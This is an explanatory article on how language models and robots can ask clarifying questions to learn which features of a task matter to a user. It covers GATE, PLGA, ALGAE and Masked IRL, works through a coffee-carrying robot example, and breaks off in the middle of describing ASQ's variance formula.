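# Language models that ask clarifying questions to find out which features a task depends on

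## Why an instruction can leave the relevant features open

People leave much of what they want out of their instructions, including which aspects of the result matter to them, often without noticing. A helper may therefore need to ask clarifying questions to find out what they meant. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write such questions, and researchers have built systems in which a model interviews a user, proposes scenarios or shows contrasting options before it acts. Getting a person to reveal what they want through questions, examples or choices is called elicitation.

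### Features, weights and rewards

A user tells a one-armed home robot at a table, "Bring me my coffee." The robot can take many routes, which differ in how far the cup stays from the laptop and from the person, and in how high above the table it travels. Each of these is a *feature*, an aspect of a situation or outcome that may affect how much a person likes it. A *feature weight* is a number for how much a feature matters to a given person and whether they prefer more or less of it. Someone who worries about spills on the keyboard puts a positive weight on distance from the laptop, and someone who expects a dropped mug to break puts a negative weight on height.

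Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives a *linear reward*:

reward = w₁ × (distance from laptop) + w₂ × (distance from person) + w₃ × (height above table)

"Reward" is a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to raise a score. Here the score only ranks routes. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses this formulation for highway driving, with features that include following distance, distance from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane. A weighted sum cannot express every wish, since a person might care about the laptop only when the cup is full. But Abbeel and Ng showed that if the true reward departs only slightly from a weighted sum of the chosen features, the learned behaviour falls short of the expert's by an amount of the same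 order.

In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), people pushed a robot arm in mid-task when it tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. The method treats each push as evidence about how much weight each feature should get. It compares the route the person seems to be pushing towards with the route the robot had planned, and shifts each feature's weight in proportion to the difference in that feature. For example, a push away from a person's body raises the weight on distance from people.

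For the coffee robot, suppose that exactly one of the three features matters to this user: distance from the laptop with probability 0.5, distance from the person with probability 0.3, or height with probability 0.2. Both the probabilities and the assumption that only one feature matters are illustrative. In the simulated coffee scene that Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built for *Asking Smarter Questions*, four features matter at once (the fourth is how upright the cup stays), and an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen are distractions that should not matter.

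### Several rewards behind one instruction

"Bring me my coffee" fits all three rewards equally well. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) call this *task ambiguity*, meaning that more than one task is consistent with the instructions or examples given. It differs from a clear task with an ambiguous input, such as finding out whom "her" refers to in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone".

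In one experiment, each test sentence had two properties that could decide its label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. People saw one example of each label, with the deciding category blanked out of the instruction, and scored about 50%, the same as guessing. When the instruction named the category, they were perfect on all but one of the six tasks. The study also tested language models, but they were from the GPT-3 generation and their scores are out of date. Shared expectations can sometimes fill in what an instruction leaves out. When the deciding property was whether the sentence contained a negation, people got everything right even with the category blanked out, perhaps because a "not" is so conspicuous.

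Demonstrations may not show which features matter either. Suppose that on Monday the laptop is directly in front of the user, and that, for simplicity, the robot measures each feature once, halfway along the route. The user guides the arm around the far edge of the table, where the cup is 0.7 metres from the laptop, 0.9 from the person and 0.1 above the table. A straight line would have given 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The demonstrated route is better on every feature, so a robot using any of the three rewards will copy it and satisfy the user.

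On Tuesday the user moves the laptop to the far edge of the table, and clutter makes the arm rise a little at either side.

| Route on Tuesday | Distance from laptop (m) | Distance from person (m) | Height above table (m) | The reward that ranks it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the far edge | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Distance from the person |
| Across the middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | Height |
| Close by the person | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Distance from the laptop |

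Each reward now leads to a different route. If the robot uses the laptop reward but the user cares about hot coffee near their body, it takes the worst of the three routes. The robot would have had the wrong reward on Monday too, but nothing that day could have revealed it.

A reward written by hand can also leave relevant features open. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who tests a delivery robot on grass and dirt and rewards it for reaching the target while keeping off the grass. Her tests include no lava, so a reward that ignores lava and one that penalises it produce identical behaviour. The difference appears only when the robot meets lava and, under the reward that ignores it, drives in. In a variant, two sensor readings always agree during training but disagree in the field. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot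 should treat rewards that lead to similar behaviour in training as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote down. A robot that keeps this uncertainty can plan cautiously or ask for help.

Collecting more data of the same sort does not remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward behind it. They show that, for a class of problems in which the agent acts with some randomness, demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can identify it. In the coffee case, a single demonstration on Tuesday's table would very probably resolve the ambiguity, but the system can ask the user about the moved laptop on Monday, before that demonstration is available.

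### Belief, and how an answer changes it

The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are degrees of belief. The 0.5 means that, given the evidence so far, the system should treat the laptop reward as equally likely to be right or wrong. It does not mean that half of all users care about laptops. In this literature, "belief" is a technical term for such a list of probabilities.

Bayes' rule updates the list of hypotheses by multiplying each one's probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, then dividing every product by their total so that they add up to one. Applying it requires a model of how people produce evidence. A common choice, also used in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), assumes that people are exponentially more likely to pick options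 that score higher on their own reward. A single number, β, sets how reliable they are. At zero they choose at random, and at very large values they hardly ever err.

Monday's demonstration scores 0.5 higher than the straight line on each of the three rewards. Under this model, with just those two routes to choose from, the user's choice therefore has probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5β)), or about 0.99 if β is 10, whichever reward is the true one. Multiplying all three beliefs by the same probability and dividing by their total leaves them at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and twenty more demonstrations on the same table would not change them.

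Human teachers add a difficulty of their own. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup and concentrates on keeping it upright, so that the cup passes the laptop at varying distances. The person does care about the laptop; controlling everything at once was simply too hard. To capture this, Merker and colleagues replace the single β with one per feature, which stands for how much attention the person paid to it:

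probability of a route ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

where φ is the value of a feature on that route. Attention and weight enter only as a product. If attention to the laptop is near zero, its term vanishes whatever the weight is, and someone who is indifferent to the laptop leaves the same data as someone who was busy with the cup. The feature is then underspecified. It can also happen with a fully attentive teacher, if the training scene holds a feature constant or makes it hard to exercise, as when all the obstacles sit at the edge of the workspace.

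An answer to a question can separate hypotheses that the demonstrations cannot. Suppose the robot starts with probabilities of 0.5 for the laptop hypothesis, 0.3 for the person hypothesis and 0.2 for height. It asks "Does distance from the laptop matter?", and this user answers such questions correctly nine times in ten. If the user says "no", the laptop hypothesis gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, the person hypothesis 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and height 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Dividing each by their total, 0.5, gives new probabilities of 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36. If the user had said "yes", they would have been 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. More copying on Monday's table could not have separated the hypotheses, though after a "no" the robot still has two plausible candidates.

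The three rewards make up the robot's *hypothesis space*, the set of all accounts of the user's wishes that the system can represent. Most working systems have a much larger space, typically every combination of weights on a fixed set of features. Combinations that differ only in overall scale count as the same hypothesis, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking of routes unchanged. However large the space is, updating cannot add a hypothesis to it, because updating only multiplies the probabilities of hypotheses already there.

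Suppose the user minds coffee passing over a stack of printed papers, which is not one of the robot's three features. The robot asks about each feature and hears "no" three times. Each hypothesis has now been multiplied by 0.1 once and by 0.9 twice, so after normalizing, the beliefs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again. A human listener would by now suspect that the user cared about something else, but the update can't show this because it only weighs the hypotheses against one another. Bobu and colleagues give a physical version, in which a person presses a robot's arm down to keep cups near the table, but the robot's model has no feature for distance to the table. The standard update then treats the push as evidence about some feature the model does have. Their system instead estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains the person's input, which is one way to notice a missing feature.

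### Why users do not simply say more

Writing a fuller instruction is hard because users have to name the features that matter, weigh them against each other, and foresee how they will interact in unusual cases (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*).

People can have trouble naming the relevant features, even when these are things they know well about themselves. Li and colleagues give the example of a reader who says they like news about science, especially AI and outer space, but not finance. The reader mentions that they play tennis and read a lot about it only when a model asks about hobbies. Moral judgements are harder still, since people may be unable to say which aspects of a case are influencing their judgement.

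Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed he could confidently write down the reward for "driving well". They could easily list the considerations, but they didn't know how much weight to give each one. The engineers they spoke to in industry adjusted rewards by hand until the behaviour looked right.

A user who tells a robot to "keep the cup away from me and the laptop" has named two features and will think the instruction is clear, but it doesn't specify which should take priority when the robot cannot keep the cup well clear of both.

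In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that language models inferred unstated requirements by default 41.1% of the time, so leaving them out is often harmless. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or wording, sometimes with accuracy drops of more than 20%. Spelling out every requirement did not consistently help either, because models can reliably follow only a limited number of instructions and the requirements can conflict. This is some reason to find out which few requirements matter to the user and state those.

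### What a system that asks has to decide

Li and colleagues define the system's goal as maximising a weighted difference between two quantities. The first is how well its predictions agree with the user's own judgements, and the second is the effort the user spends to reach that agreement.

In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a method Li and colleagues propose, a language model writes the questions and asks them in free-form conversation. The system also needs a list of candidate features to ask about, and a real kitchen has far more than three. The designer must then choose the form of the questions. The robot can ask about a feature in the abstract ("Does distance from the laptop matter?") or show the user two of Tuesday's routes and let them pick one. Within either form, some questions are more useful than others. A standard measure of this is expected information gain, the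 amount by which a question should reduce the system's uncertainty, averaged over the possible answers.

Often a system should ask no questions. On Monday all three rewards lead to the same route, so answering a question would take the user a moment without changing how the coffee arrives. On Tuesday, acting on the most likely reward means taking the wrong route half the time. A system has to tell these situations apart and also notice when the user's answers fit nothing on its list, as with the stack of papers.

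Experiments can test whether current language models ask clarifying questions unprompted, whether training can teach them to, and how much the questions burden users. Someone who must answer several questions each time they ask a robot for coffee may prefer to get it themselves. Asking can also change what the user wants. A user who had never thought about their laptop may start to want the cup kept away from it once the robot has asked.

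## Having a language model interview the user

GATE needs only a language model and two prompts. The model uses one prompt to write the next question for the user, and the other to predict from the finished conversation how the user would judge a new case. Li and colleagues used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for both tasks, without further training. That model is now several generations old, so their results show what the method achieved in 2023.

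### Two prompts and a transcript

The questioning prompt begins with what the system must learn, such as which topics a user likes to read about online. For articles, Li and colleagues also advised the model to seek breadth over depth and not to treat any answer as complete. The transcript of earlier questions and answers comes next. The prompt ends with an instruction to ask the most informative question about something the transcript does not yet cover. The question should be in plain words and small enough to answer easily. After each answer, the system adds the exchange to the transcript and sends the whole prompt again.

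To predict the user's answers, GPT-4 receives the transcript and one test case. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the user is to say "yes", and has to make its best guess even if the transcript contains nothing relevant.

GATE has no list of features, no weights and no table of probabilities like the coffee robot's. If a user says they would hate to spill coffee on their keyboard, that sentence stays in the transcript, and the model must judge again for each route how close to the laptop is too close. An advantage is that the user can bring up anything, including a stack of papers that no designer thought of. But nobody can look up the probability the system assigns to each account of the user's wishes, or calculate which question would narrow those accounts down most. GPT-4 is prompted to ask the "most informative" question, but nothing in GATE measures whether it does.

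### Examples, yes-or-no questions and open questions

Li and colleagues tried three kinds of question, using one kind per interview. Participants could answer at any length and in any form.

In *generative active learning*, the model invents a concrete case and the user judges it. In an interview about when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, GPT-4 described someone who steals one to feed their family from a large corporation that would not notice the loss. The participant probably had no problem with that, but added that stealing the bread to get back at the corporation would be wrong. The question had not mentioned revenge, so the participant's answer introduced a new feature, the thief's motive.

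*Yes-or-no questions* ask about a general rule. In an interview about which email addresses a program should accept, GPT-4 asked whether to allow subdomains and special characters such as a plus sign or an underscore. The participant's replies went well beyond yes or no. They allowed subdomains and underscores but not plus signs, and when next asked about a length limit, they set one of 128 characters each for the username and the domain.

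*Open-ended questions* let the user answer however they like. GPT-4 asked one participant which online communities they took part in and why. The participant named Reddit, explaining that they could tune it very finely to their tastes and disliked generic feeds. GPT-4 then asked which Reddit forums they visited. Open-ended questions can draw out the most information, but they can also be too broad or too hard to answer.

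Li and colleagues first tried letting people talk freely with the model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the user's latest remark and lost track of the task. Limiting it to one type of question reduced these problems. They also warned participants in the experiment that the chatbot could not respond to their questions.

Restricting the format did not always work. Li and colleagues also ran interviews with Mixtral, one of the best open-source models in early 2024. One participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked about almost nothing else for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running, Mixtral next asked about running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic scenario.

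### Agreement against effort

Li and colleagues write the trade-off between agreement and effort as a quantity to minimise, averaged over users:

α × C(s) + β × A(f, f̂(s))

Here *s* is the specification the user has supplied, which may be a written prompt, a set of labelled examples or an interview transcript. C(s) is the effort this took the user, for instance the number of words they typed. *f* stands for the user's own judgements and f̂(s) for the model's predictions from the specification. A is the distance between them, such as the average gap over a set of test cases. α and β set the relative weight of accuracy and effort.

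Suppose a user has typed 30 words and the model's predictions are wrong for 5 of 16 articles, an average gap of 0.3125. Two more questions would cost the user 80 more words and reduce the errors to 4 of 16, a gap of 0.25. With β at 1 and α at 0.001 per word, the total rises from 0.3425 to 0.36, so the system should stop asking. If typing bothers this user half as much, α is 0.0005, the total falls from 0.3275 to 0.305, and the questions are worth asking. (These figures are illustrative.)

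GATE does not carry out this calculation. Li and colleagues gave every participant five minutes and compared how well the predictions agreed with people's judgements, so they never had to choose α. A designer therefore cannot use their results to decide when to stop.

### The experiment

Li and colleagues recruited 388 participants through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and, for the email task, also from university computer science programmes. They preregistered the experiment, filing their plan for the experiments and analyses in advance. Each participant used one method for up to five minutes and then judged every test case in their domain. GPT-4 predicted the same judgements from that person's transcript or prompt.

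| Task | Test cases | Participants | What GATE competed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which articles the person would like to read | 16 | 183 | A written prompt; labels on random articles; labels on selected articles |
| When it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread | 28 | 121 | A written prompt |
| Which strings look like valid email addresses | 54 | 84 | A written prompt |

The articles came from popular online newspapers and magazines, and participants saw only the source, the title and a one-paragraph description. Li and colleagues wrote the bread scenarios to cover a range of moral philosophies. They based the email addresses on a technical standard and included unusual characters, lengths and subdomains. People give different answers on all three tasks, so a model cannot do well just by knowing a single right answer.

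For the written prompt, participants had up to five minutes to describe their preferences in a short paragraph. The two labelling methods used a collection of 160,000 news articles. In supervised learning, participants labelled articles picked at random. In pool-based active learning, a program sorted the articles into 15 clusters by similarity and took one from each in turn, so that participants saw a varied selection. No ready-made collections existed for bread and email, so the written prompt was the only alternative tested there.

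The experiment had no condition in which people answered a good fixed list of questions. Even the program that cycled through the clusters did not use the answers. If GATE did better than a written prompt, the data do not show whether this was because GPT-4 adapted its questions to the person or because answering almost any sensible questions brings out more than a blank page does.

### Scoring the predictions

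The main measure is p(correct), the probability the model gives to the answer the user chose. If GPT-4 gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, it scores 0.8 when the user says yes and 0.2 when they say no. Li and colleagues had first asked the model for yes-or-no predictions, but it sometimes gave the same answer for an entire test set.

They also wanted to reward methods that learn quickly. After each minute of the interview, they had GPT-4 make predictions from the transcript so far and recorded how much the average p(correct) had risen since before the first question. The main score is the area under the curve of this rise over time.

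Suppose two methods both raise p(correct) by 0.10 in five minutes. The first does so steadily, with total gains of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 after each successive minute. The second has gained 0.06 after one minute and 0.10 from the second minute on. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.25 and 0.41, so the faster method scores clearly higher, although both end with the same gain. In the 2023 version of the paper, Li and colleagues say they subtracted the time GPT-4 took to respond, so the measured time leaves out some of the user's waiting.

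p(correct) also rewards confidence. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a user will say yes to some case. A model that honestly reports 0.7 will score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while a model that reports 1 will average 0.7. Answers that make the model bolder can therefore raise its p(correct) even if it is no better at telling the cases apart.

Li and colleagues also report AUROC, which does not have this problem. It is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case the user accepted than to a randomly chosen case the user rejected. The pattern was the same, but the gains were smaller, especially for open-ended questions, and varied more from person to person, so fewer were statistically significant. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's probabilities were poorly calibrated, so the same probability did not mean the same thing in every case.

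### Where the gains were significant

Li and colleagues show the gains in bar charts without printing their values, so the firm results are the direction of each gain and whether it was statistically significant. Their permutation tests check how often a difference as large would appear if the method a person used had no effect.

On articles and bread, all three kinds of question led to significantly better predictions of people's judgements than no interview, but on email only the generated examples did.

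Compared with the other ways of specifying a task, GATE did best on articles, where open-ended questions significantly outperformed the written prompt and both kinds of labelling. On bread, GATE did about as well as the written prompt, with no significant difference. On email, it significantly outperformed the prompt, but the prompt was a weak baseline that did slightly worse than giving GPT-4 no information about the user. That may be noise, though some participants also wrote rules that they broke when they saw real addresses.

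GATE's advantage was partly speed. After the full five minutes, it was still generally ahead on p(correct), but the differences were less often significant. Li and colleagues conclude that its predictions improve quickly and then level off, so a longer interview may not be worthwhile.

People who wrote prompts overestimated how well their text covered their preferences. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of this coverage in the article task was 5.3 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the bread task, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8. GATE's participants generally found the interview no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt, and Li and colleagues found no sign that the interview had shifted people's judgements.

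Participants could look back at their conversation while judging the test cases, and some did, which could have inflated the agreement. Li and colleagues told them to go by intuition if a case did not fit what they had said earlier, but could not check whether they followed this instruction. People who consult their earlier answers will probably judge more consistently with them, and that makes the model look better at prediction.

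The groups were also small, with between 19 and 31 people per method in each task, all of them English speakers in the United States. This matters most for claims about which kind of question is best, and the two versions of the paper emphasise different kinds. In 2023, Li and colleagues emphasised yes-or-no questions, which did better than written prompts in every task, though not significantly so on bread. They described GATE as "often more informative" than prompts or labels and counted improvements over prompts in 6 of 10 settings on the absolute score and 7 of 10 on the area under the curve. They do not list the ten settings, and three kinds of question in three tasks make only nine. In the 2025 ICLR version, they emphasised open-ended questions, which matched prompts on bread and outperformed them on the other two tasks.

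Both versions report the same number of participants in the same groups, so the change is one of emphasis. The email task represented gathering software requirements in 2023, but in 2025 it represented finding out how much a person knows so that teaching can be adapted to them. The later version also corrects the informal statement of the objective, which had added the user's effort to the agreement, as if a good system should increase both. The experiment gives stronger evidence that being asked questions helps than it does for any ranking of the three kinds of question.

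### Other models and simulated users

For the 2025 version, Li and colleagues tested whether the results depended on using GPT-4. On articles, Mixtral did about as well as GPT-4 at both asking the questions and predicting from the answers, even though it tended to focus on one topic.

They also gave the transcripts that GPT-4 had collected to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, for prediction. Open-ended questions still significantly outperformed all the alternatives on articles, but the email results were weaker because GPT-4o took careless answers more literally. For example, one participant said that an address did not need a full stop after the @ sign, and then accepted an ordinary address that had one. GPT-4o wrongly predicted that the participant would reject the address, while GPT-4 correctly predicted a yes.

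Interviews with people are slow and expensive, so Li and colleagues tried replacing the participants with language models that played characters, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons and likes to travel. The methods that did well with simulated users generally also did well with people on articles and email, but not on the moral question about stealing bread. This is perhaps because a one-line description such as "you subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics" leaves out most of what goes into a person's moral judgement. Researchers who test interviewing systems on simulated users should therefore be wary of the results when the task involves values.

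### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated GATE's experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. Several newer studies test parts of it.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared examples with written prompts using Claude Opus 4.5. Their 267 participants chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Later they made 13 similar choices themselves. An agent that saw only the earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, compared with 71% for an agent that saw only the written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

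So people still had trouble writing down what they wanted, even for a much stronger model to read. They had the information they needed, since they could see their earlier choices as they wrote. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they were about as useful as the choices themselves. But the gap is only three percentage points, and the task is simpler than GATE's in one respect. Each lottery came with summary figures, such as its average payment and its smallest and largest prize, so participants already had a list of likely features and mainly needed to convey how much each one mattered.

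Ellis and Huang also kept participants from consulting their earlier answers to stay consistent, by not telling them during the later choices that these would be used to grade the agents. About half of the participants did better by showing their choices, a quarter did better by writing, and the rest did equally well either way. When asked which agent should decide for them, people picked the better one no more often than chance, so a system that lets users choose how to express their preferences can't count on them to choose well.

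Language models have also become more capable interviewers. In *LLMREI* (2025), a language model interviewed people about what a piece of software should do, which is close to the original purpose of GATE's email task. About half of its questions depended strongly on earlier answers, and raters judged its communication skills better than those of human interviewers. A short prompt brought out more requirements than a long one with detailed advice on asking questions, and across all its interviews every requirement came up at least once. The long prompt was better at avoiding overlong questions and at ending with a summary. These results suggest that the derailments that led Li and colleagues to abandon free conversation are less of an obstacle now, although the comparison is loose because the studies set different tasks. Dou and Liu extend GATE in *TO-GATE*, working on both the clarifying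 questions and how the model summarises the user's responses.

A longer interview does not guarantee better predictions. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a language model interviewed people for an hour, and a model then used each interview to predict the person's decisions on questions of value. Its predictions were no better than those of a model that knew nothing about the person, or than guessing the majority's answer. This was true whether the follow-up questions adapted to the person or were the same for everyone.

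GATE's experiment did not compare interviews with always guessing the majority's answer, which is a demanding baseline. People's answers to the test cases had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means an even split, so this baseline would have been right somewhere between 62% and 78% of the time. Li and colleagues showed that interviews improve on GPT-4's guesses about a stranger, which may be easier to beat.

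In two audits, language models searched the one-hour interviews for the source of the errors, and no human checked their work. For most wrong predictions, they found nothing in the transcript that favoured one option over the other. Where there was related material, it matched the person's actual answer less often than the majority's answer did. The study could rule out only improvements of more than about three percentage points. Participants also answered the fixed follow-up questions after making their decisions, which may have influenced their replies.

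The paper's explanation is that interviews bring out people's traits but not the policies they use to make decisions. GATE's interviews were much closer to the decisions being predicted, since people talked about stealing bread and then judged cases of it. An interviewer for the coffee robot could spend an hour learning that a user is tidy and cautious and still not know whether the robot should keep the cup away from the laptop or from the user.

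## Drawing up the list of features that might matter

GATE doesn't keep a list of features, but a robot that learns a weight for each feature needs one. If the list omits something the user cares about, the robot can't learn it from any amount of evidence. If the list is long, the robot may infer that the user took a detour to avoid a fork when they were avoiding a laptop, or take up the user's time with questions about the fork.

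A system can build its list from a language model's general knowledge, from differences between the user's behaviour and the robot's, or from how much the user's demonstrations vary.

### What a language model already knows

Language models learn about kitchens, spills and electronics from their training text, so they can propose features before the user has shown them anything. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses this knowledge to decide what a robot should look at. A program turns the camera image into a text list of objects and their colours or textures. The language model picks out the items that matter for the instruction, and the system blanks out the rest of the image. The robot then learns to imitate the user from these simplified images, which keeps it from relying on incidental details, such as a flower that happened to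 be nearby.

Given the instruction "throw away the can", the model keeps only the can and the bin in the simplified images. It omits a drill on the floor, so the robot cannot learn to avoid the drill even if the user always steers around it. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called PLGA, which looks for behaviour that the instruction cannot explain. It compares two demonstrations of the same instruction whose simplified scenes are identical. If the user's routes clearly differ, something the instruction left out has probably affected the user's choice.

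GPT-4 then receives the objects that the two scenes share, the objects that differ, and a statement that the user took different routes. It proposes hidden preferences, such as "avoid electronics", with confidence scores that add up to one. PLGA computes the entropy of these scores, which is higher when the confidence is spread more evenly across the guesses. If the entropy is below 1.0, the robot adopts the top guess. Otherwise it asks the user to describe their preference in words. GPT-4 then goes through the object types and colours one at a time and decides which to keep, given the instruction and the preference. "Avoid electronics" restores the drill to the list and adds a laptop that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

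Suppose GPT-4 gives three guesses scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.92 bits, so the robot acts without asking. If the scores are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.57 bits and the robot asks. A 55–45 split between two guesses has an entropy of 0.99 bits, so the robot would act even though GPT-4 scored them almost equally. It would also act without asking if GPT-4 were confident in a wrong guess.

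Peng and colleagues first tested PLGA on a simulated robot arm, without having it ask the user questions. Each of the nine scenarios had an unstated preference that most people would share, such as picking only ripe tomatoes or sweeping food around a stove when the stove is hot. The robot was given 20 demonstrations per scenario, and some test scenes contained objects or colours that were absent from training. PLGA tended to succeed more often than either the instruction-only method or imitation from raw images, but the difference was statistically significant in only four of the nine scenarios.

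A second experiment covered preferences that a model could not know, such as a person's favourite food. GPT-4's guesses had higher entropy on these tasks than on the generic ones, as they should. But Peng and colleagues used this same comparison to choose the threshold of 1.0, so they have not shown that the threshold works on new tasks.

Twelve participants stated their preferences in words and, in another condition, edited the model's list of relevant features by hand. Stating a preference took significantly less effort and was less frustrating, and participants rated their own performance about the same in both conditions. Robots trained with the stated preferences outperformed robots that had received no answer. Among the robots without an answer, those that used only the instruction did best, which suggests that acting on a guess about someone's preference was worse than ignoring the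 preference. All participants stated their preferences, so the study shows the value of an answer but does not test whether the robot asks at the right time.

Peng and colleagues also ran PLGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. In the demonstrations, the user walked it over a shirt on the floor but around a drill. In new scenes, it walked over a pair of trousers and avoided a laptop. Most of the failures came from the program that describes the camera image, which sometimes detected an object but could not describe it well, so the language model could not properly assess whether the object mattered to the user. PLGA also does not use information about how the user's route changed, so it can add the laptop to the list of features but not the distance the cup should keep from it.

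### Comparing the user's route with the robot's

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, make use of the routes themselves. Their method, ALGAE, asks the user nothing beyond the demonstrations. It starts with a single feature, distance to the goal, and repeats four steps:

1. Fit the feature weights to the user's demonstrations and compute the best route under the resulting reward.
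2. Give GPT-4o this route as the incorrect one and a demonstration as the correct one, and ask for one new feature that explains what the user did better.
3. Have GPT-4o write code that calculates the feature from the positions of the robot and the objects.
4. Add the feature to the list.

ALGAE stops when the robot's best route comes close enough to the user's.

On Monday's table, the user's route was better than the straight line by the same amount on all three features, so GPT-4o cannot tell from the contrast which one the user had in mind and has to rely on general knowledge. If it picks the laptop, the robot's new best route matches the user's and ALGAE stops, even though the person and the height are still missing from the list. The mistake only shows on Tuesday, when the laptop has moved. A contrast between the routes can therefore show that the list is incomplete, but the routes can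 also match when features are missing.

Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE in a simulated coffee scene, each time leaving one feature that mattered off the list. They compared it with two methods that had GPT-4o propose all the features at once from a description of the task. One method learned the weights from the demonstrations, and the other had GPT-4o guess them too. The scores below run from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best. In each cell, the first number is for tests with a new goal and the second is for tests in which the relevant object had moved.

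| Missing feature | One feature at a time, by contrast (ALGAE) | All features at once, weights learned | All features at once, weights guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 0.63 / 0.61 |
| Height above table | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| How upright the cup stays | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.59 | 0.58 / 0.58 |
| Distance from person | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.53 |

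Random routes scored between 0.34 and 0.39. ALGAE has a large lead on the laptop feature and a smaller lead on height and uprightness. It has no lead on distance from the person, although Peng and colleagues describe it as better across all features. They ran each test only three times, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Peng and colleagues inspected the longer lists and found many irrelevant features. A learner can easily give such features weight when it has only a few demonstrations. If the user's route around the laptop also happened to pass far from the fork, a robot with the fork on its list may learn to avoid forks, and will then take a needless detour when someone moves one. The problem was worse on a real Spot robot in a cluttered room, where the lists included the robot's position relative to every object and ALGAE's lead was larger than in simulation.

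These tests gave ALGAE some help. The prompt for the coffee scene told GPT-4o that the cup was fragile and at risk of slipping, and the only objects it listed besides the table were the person and the laptop. Peng and colleagues also used the true features to judge whether the robot's route was close enough to the user's, and a robot in someone's kitchen would not have those. They suggest that the user could make this judgement instead, but ALGAE would then have to ask the user a question, which it does not do now. ALGAE also never removes a feature, so a wrong guess stays on the list and the learner has to learn to give it no weight.

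### What an instruction can rule out

An instruction can help to shorten a long list. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, describe a coffee scene with 19 numbers, which give the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. For an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. The robot then learns a reward from the demonstrations, with a penalty for depending on anything GPT-4o has marked as irrelevant:

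training loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when an irrelevant number changes at random

Here λ sets how strongly the marks count. Since this is only a penalty, the robot can still use a number that GPT-4o has wrongly marked as irrelevant if the demonstrations clearly show that it matters. When Hwang and colleagues instead deleted the numbers marked irrelevant, GPT-4o's mistakes hurt performance. With the penalty, performance stayed good despite the mistakes, and a robot that had the instruction but no marks needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

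With clear instructions, GPT-4o kept every relevant number, and 79% of the numbers it kept were relevant. With ambiguous instructions such as "Stay away" or "Table", it kept 91% of the relevant numbers, and 53% of the numbers it kept were relevant.

Hwang and colleagues used the same kind of contrast as ALGAE to resolve the ambiguity. GPT-5 compared the user's demonstration with the shortest path and rewrote "Stay away" as, for example, "Stay away from the table". In tests where only one feature mattered, its suggestions included the correct reading 76.4% of the time. With the rewritten instructions, a larger share of what GPT-4o selected was relevant (71%). But it kept only 88% of the numbers that mattered, so the clarification did not make it less likely to drop something important.

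This approach treats whatever the instruction leaves out as irrelevant. That is reasonable for "Stay away from the laptop" if the laptop is all the person cares about. But "Bring me my coffee" mentions none of the features that matter, so the model would wrongly treat the laptop as irrelevant.

### Which features the demonstrations have taught

Merker and colleagues, in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from an existing list of features and look for those that the demonstrations leave underspecified. They reason that teachers keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it and let it vary when they are not.

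Their method, ASQ, therefore calculates the variance of each feature across the demonstrations:

variance = sum of (value in each demonstration − average value)² ÷ (number of demonstrations − 1)

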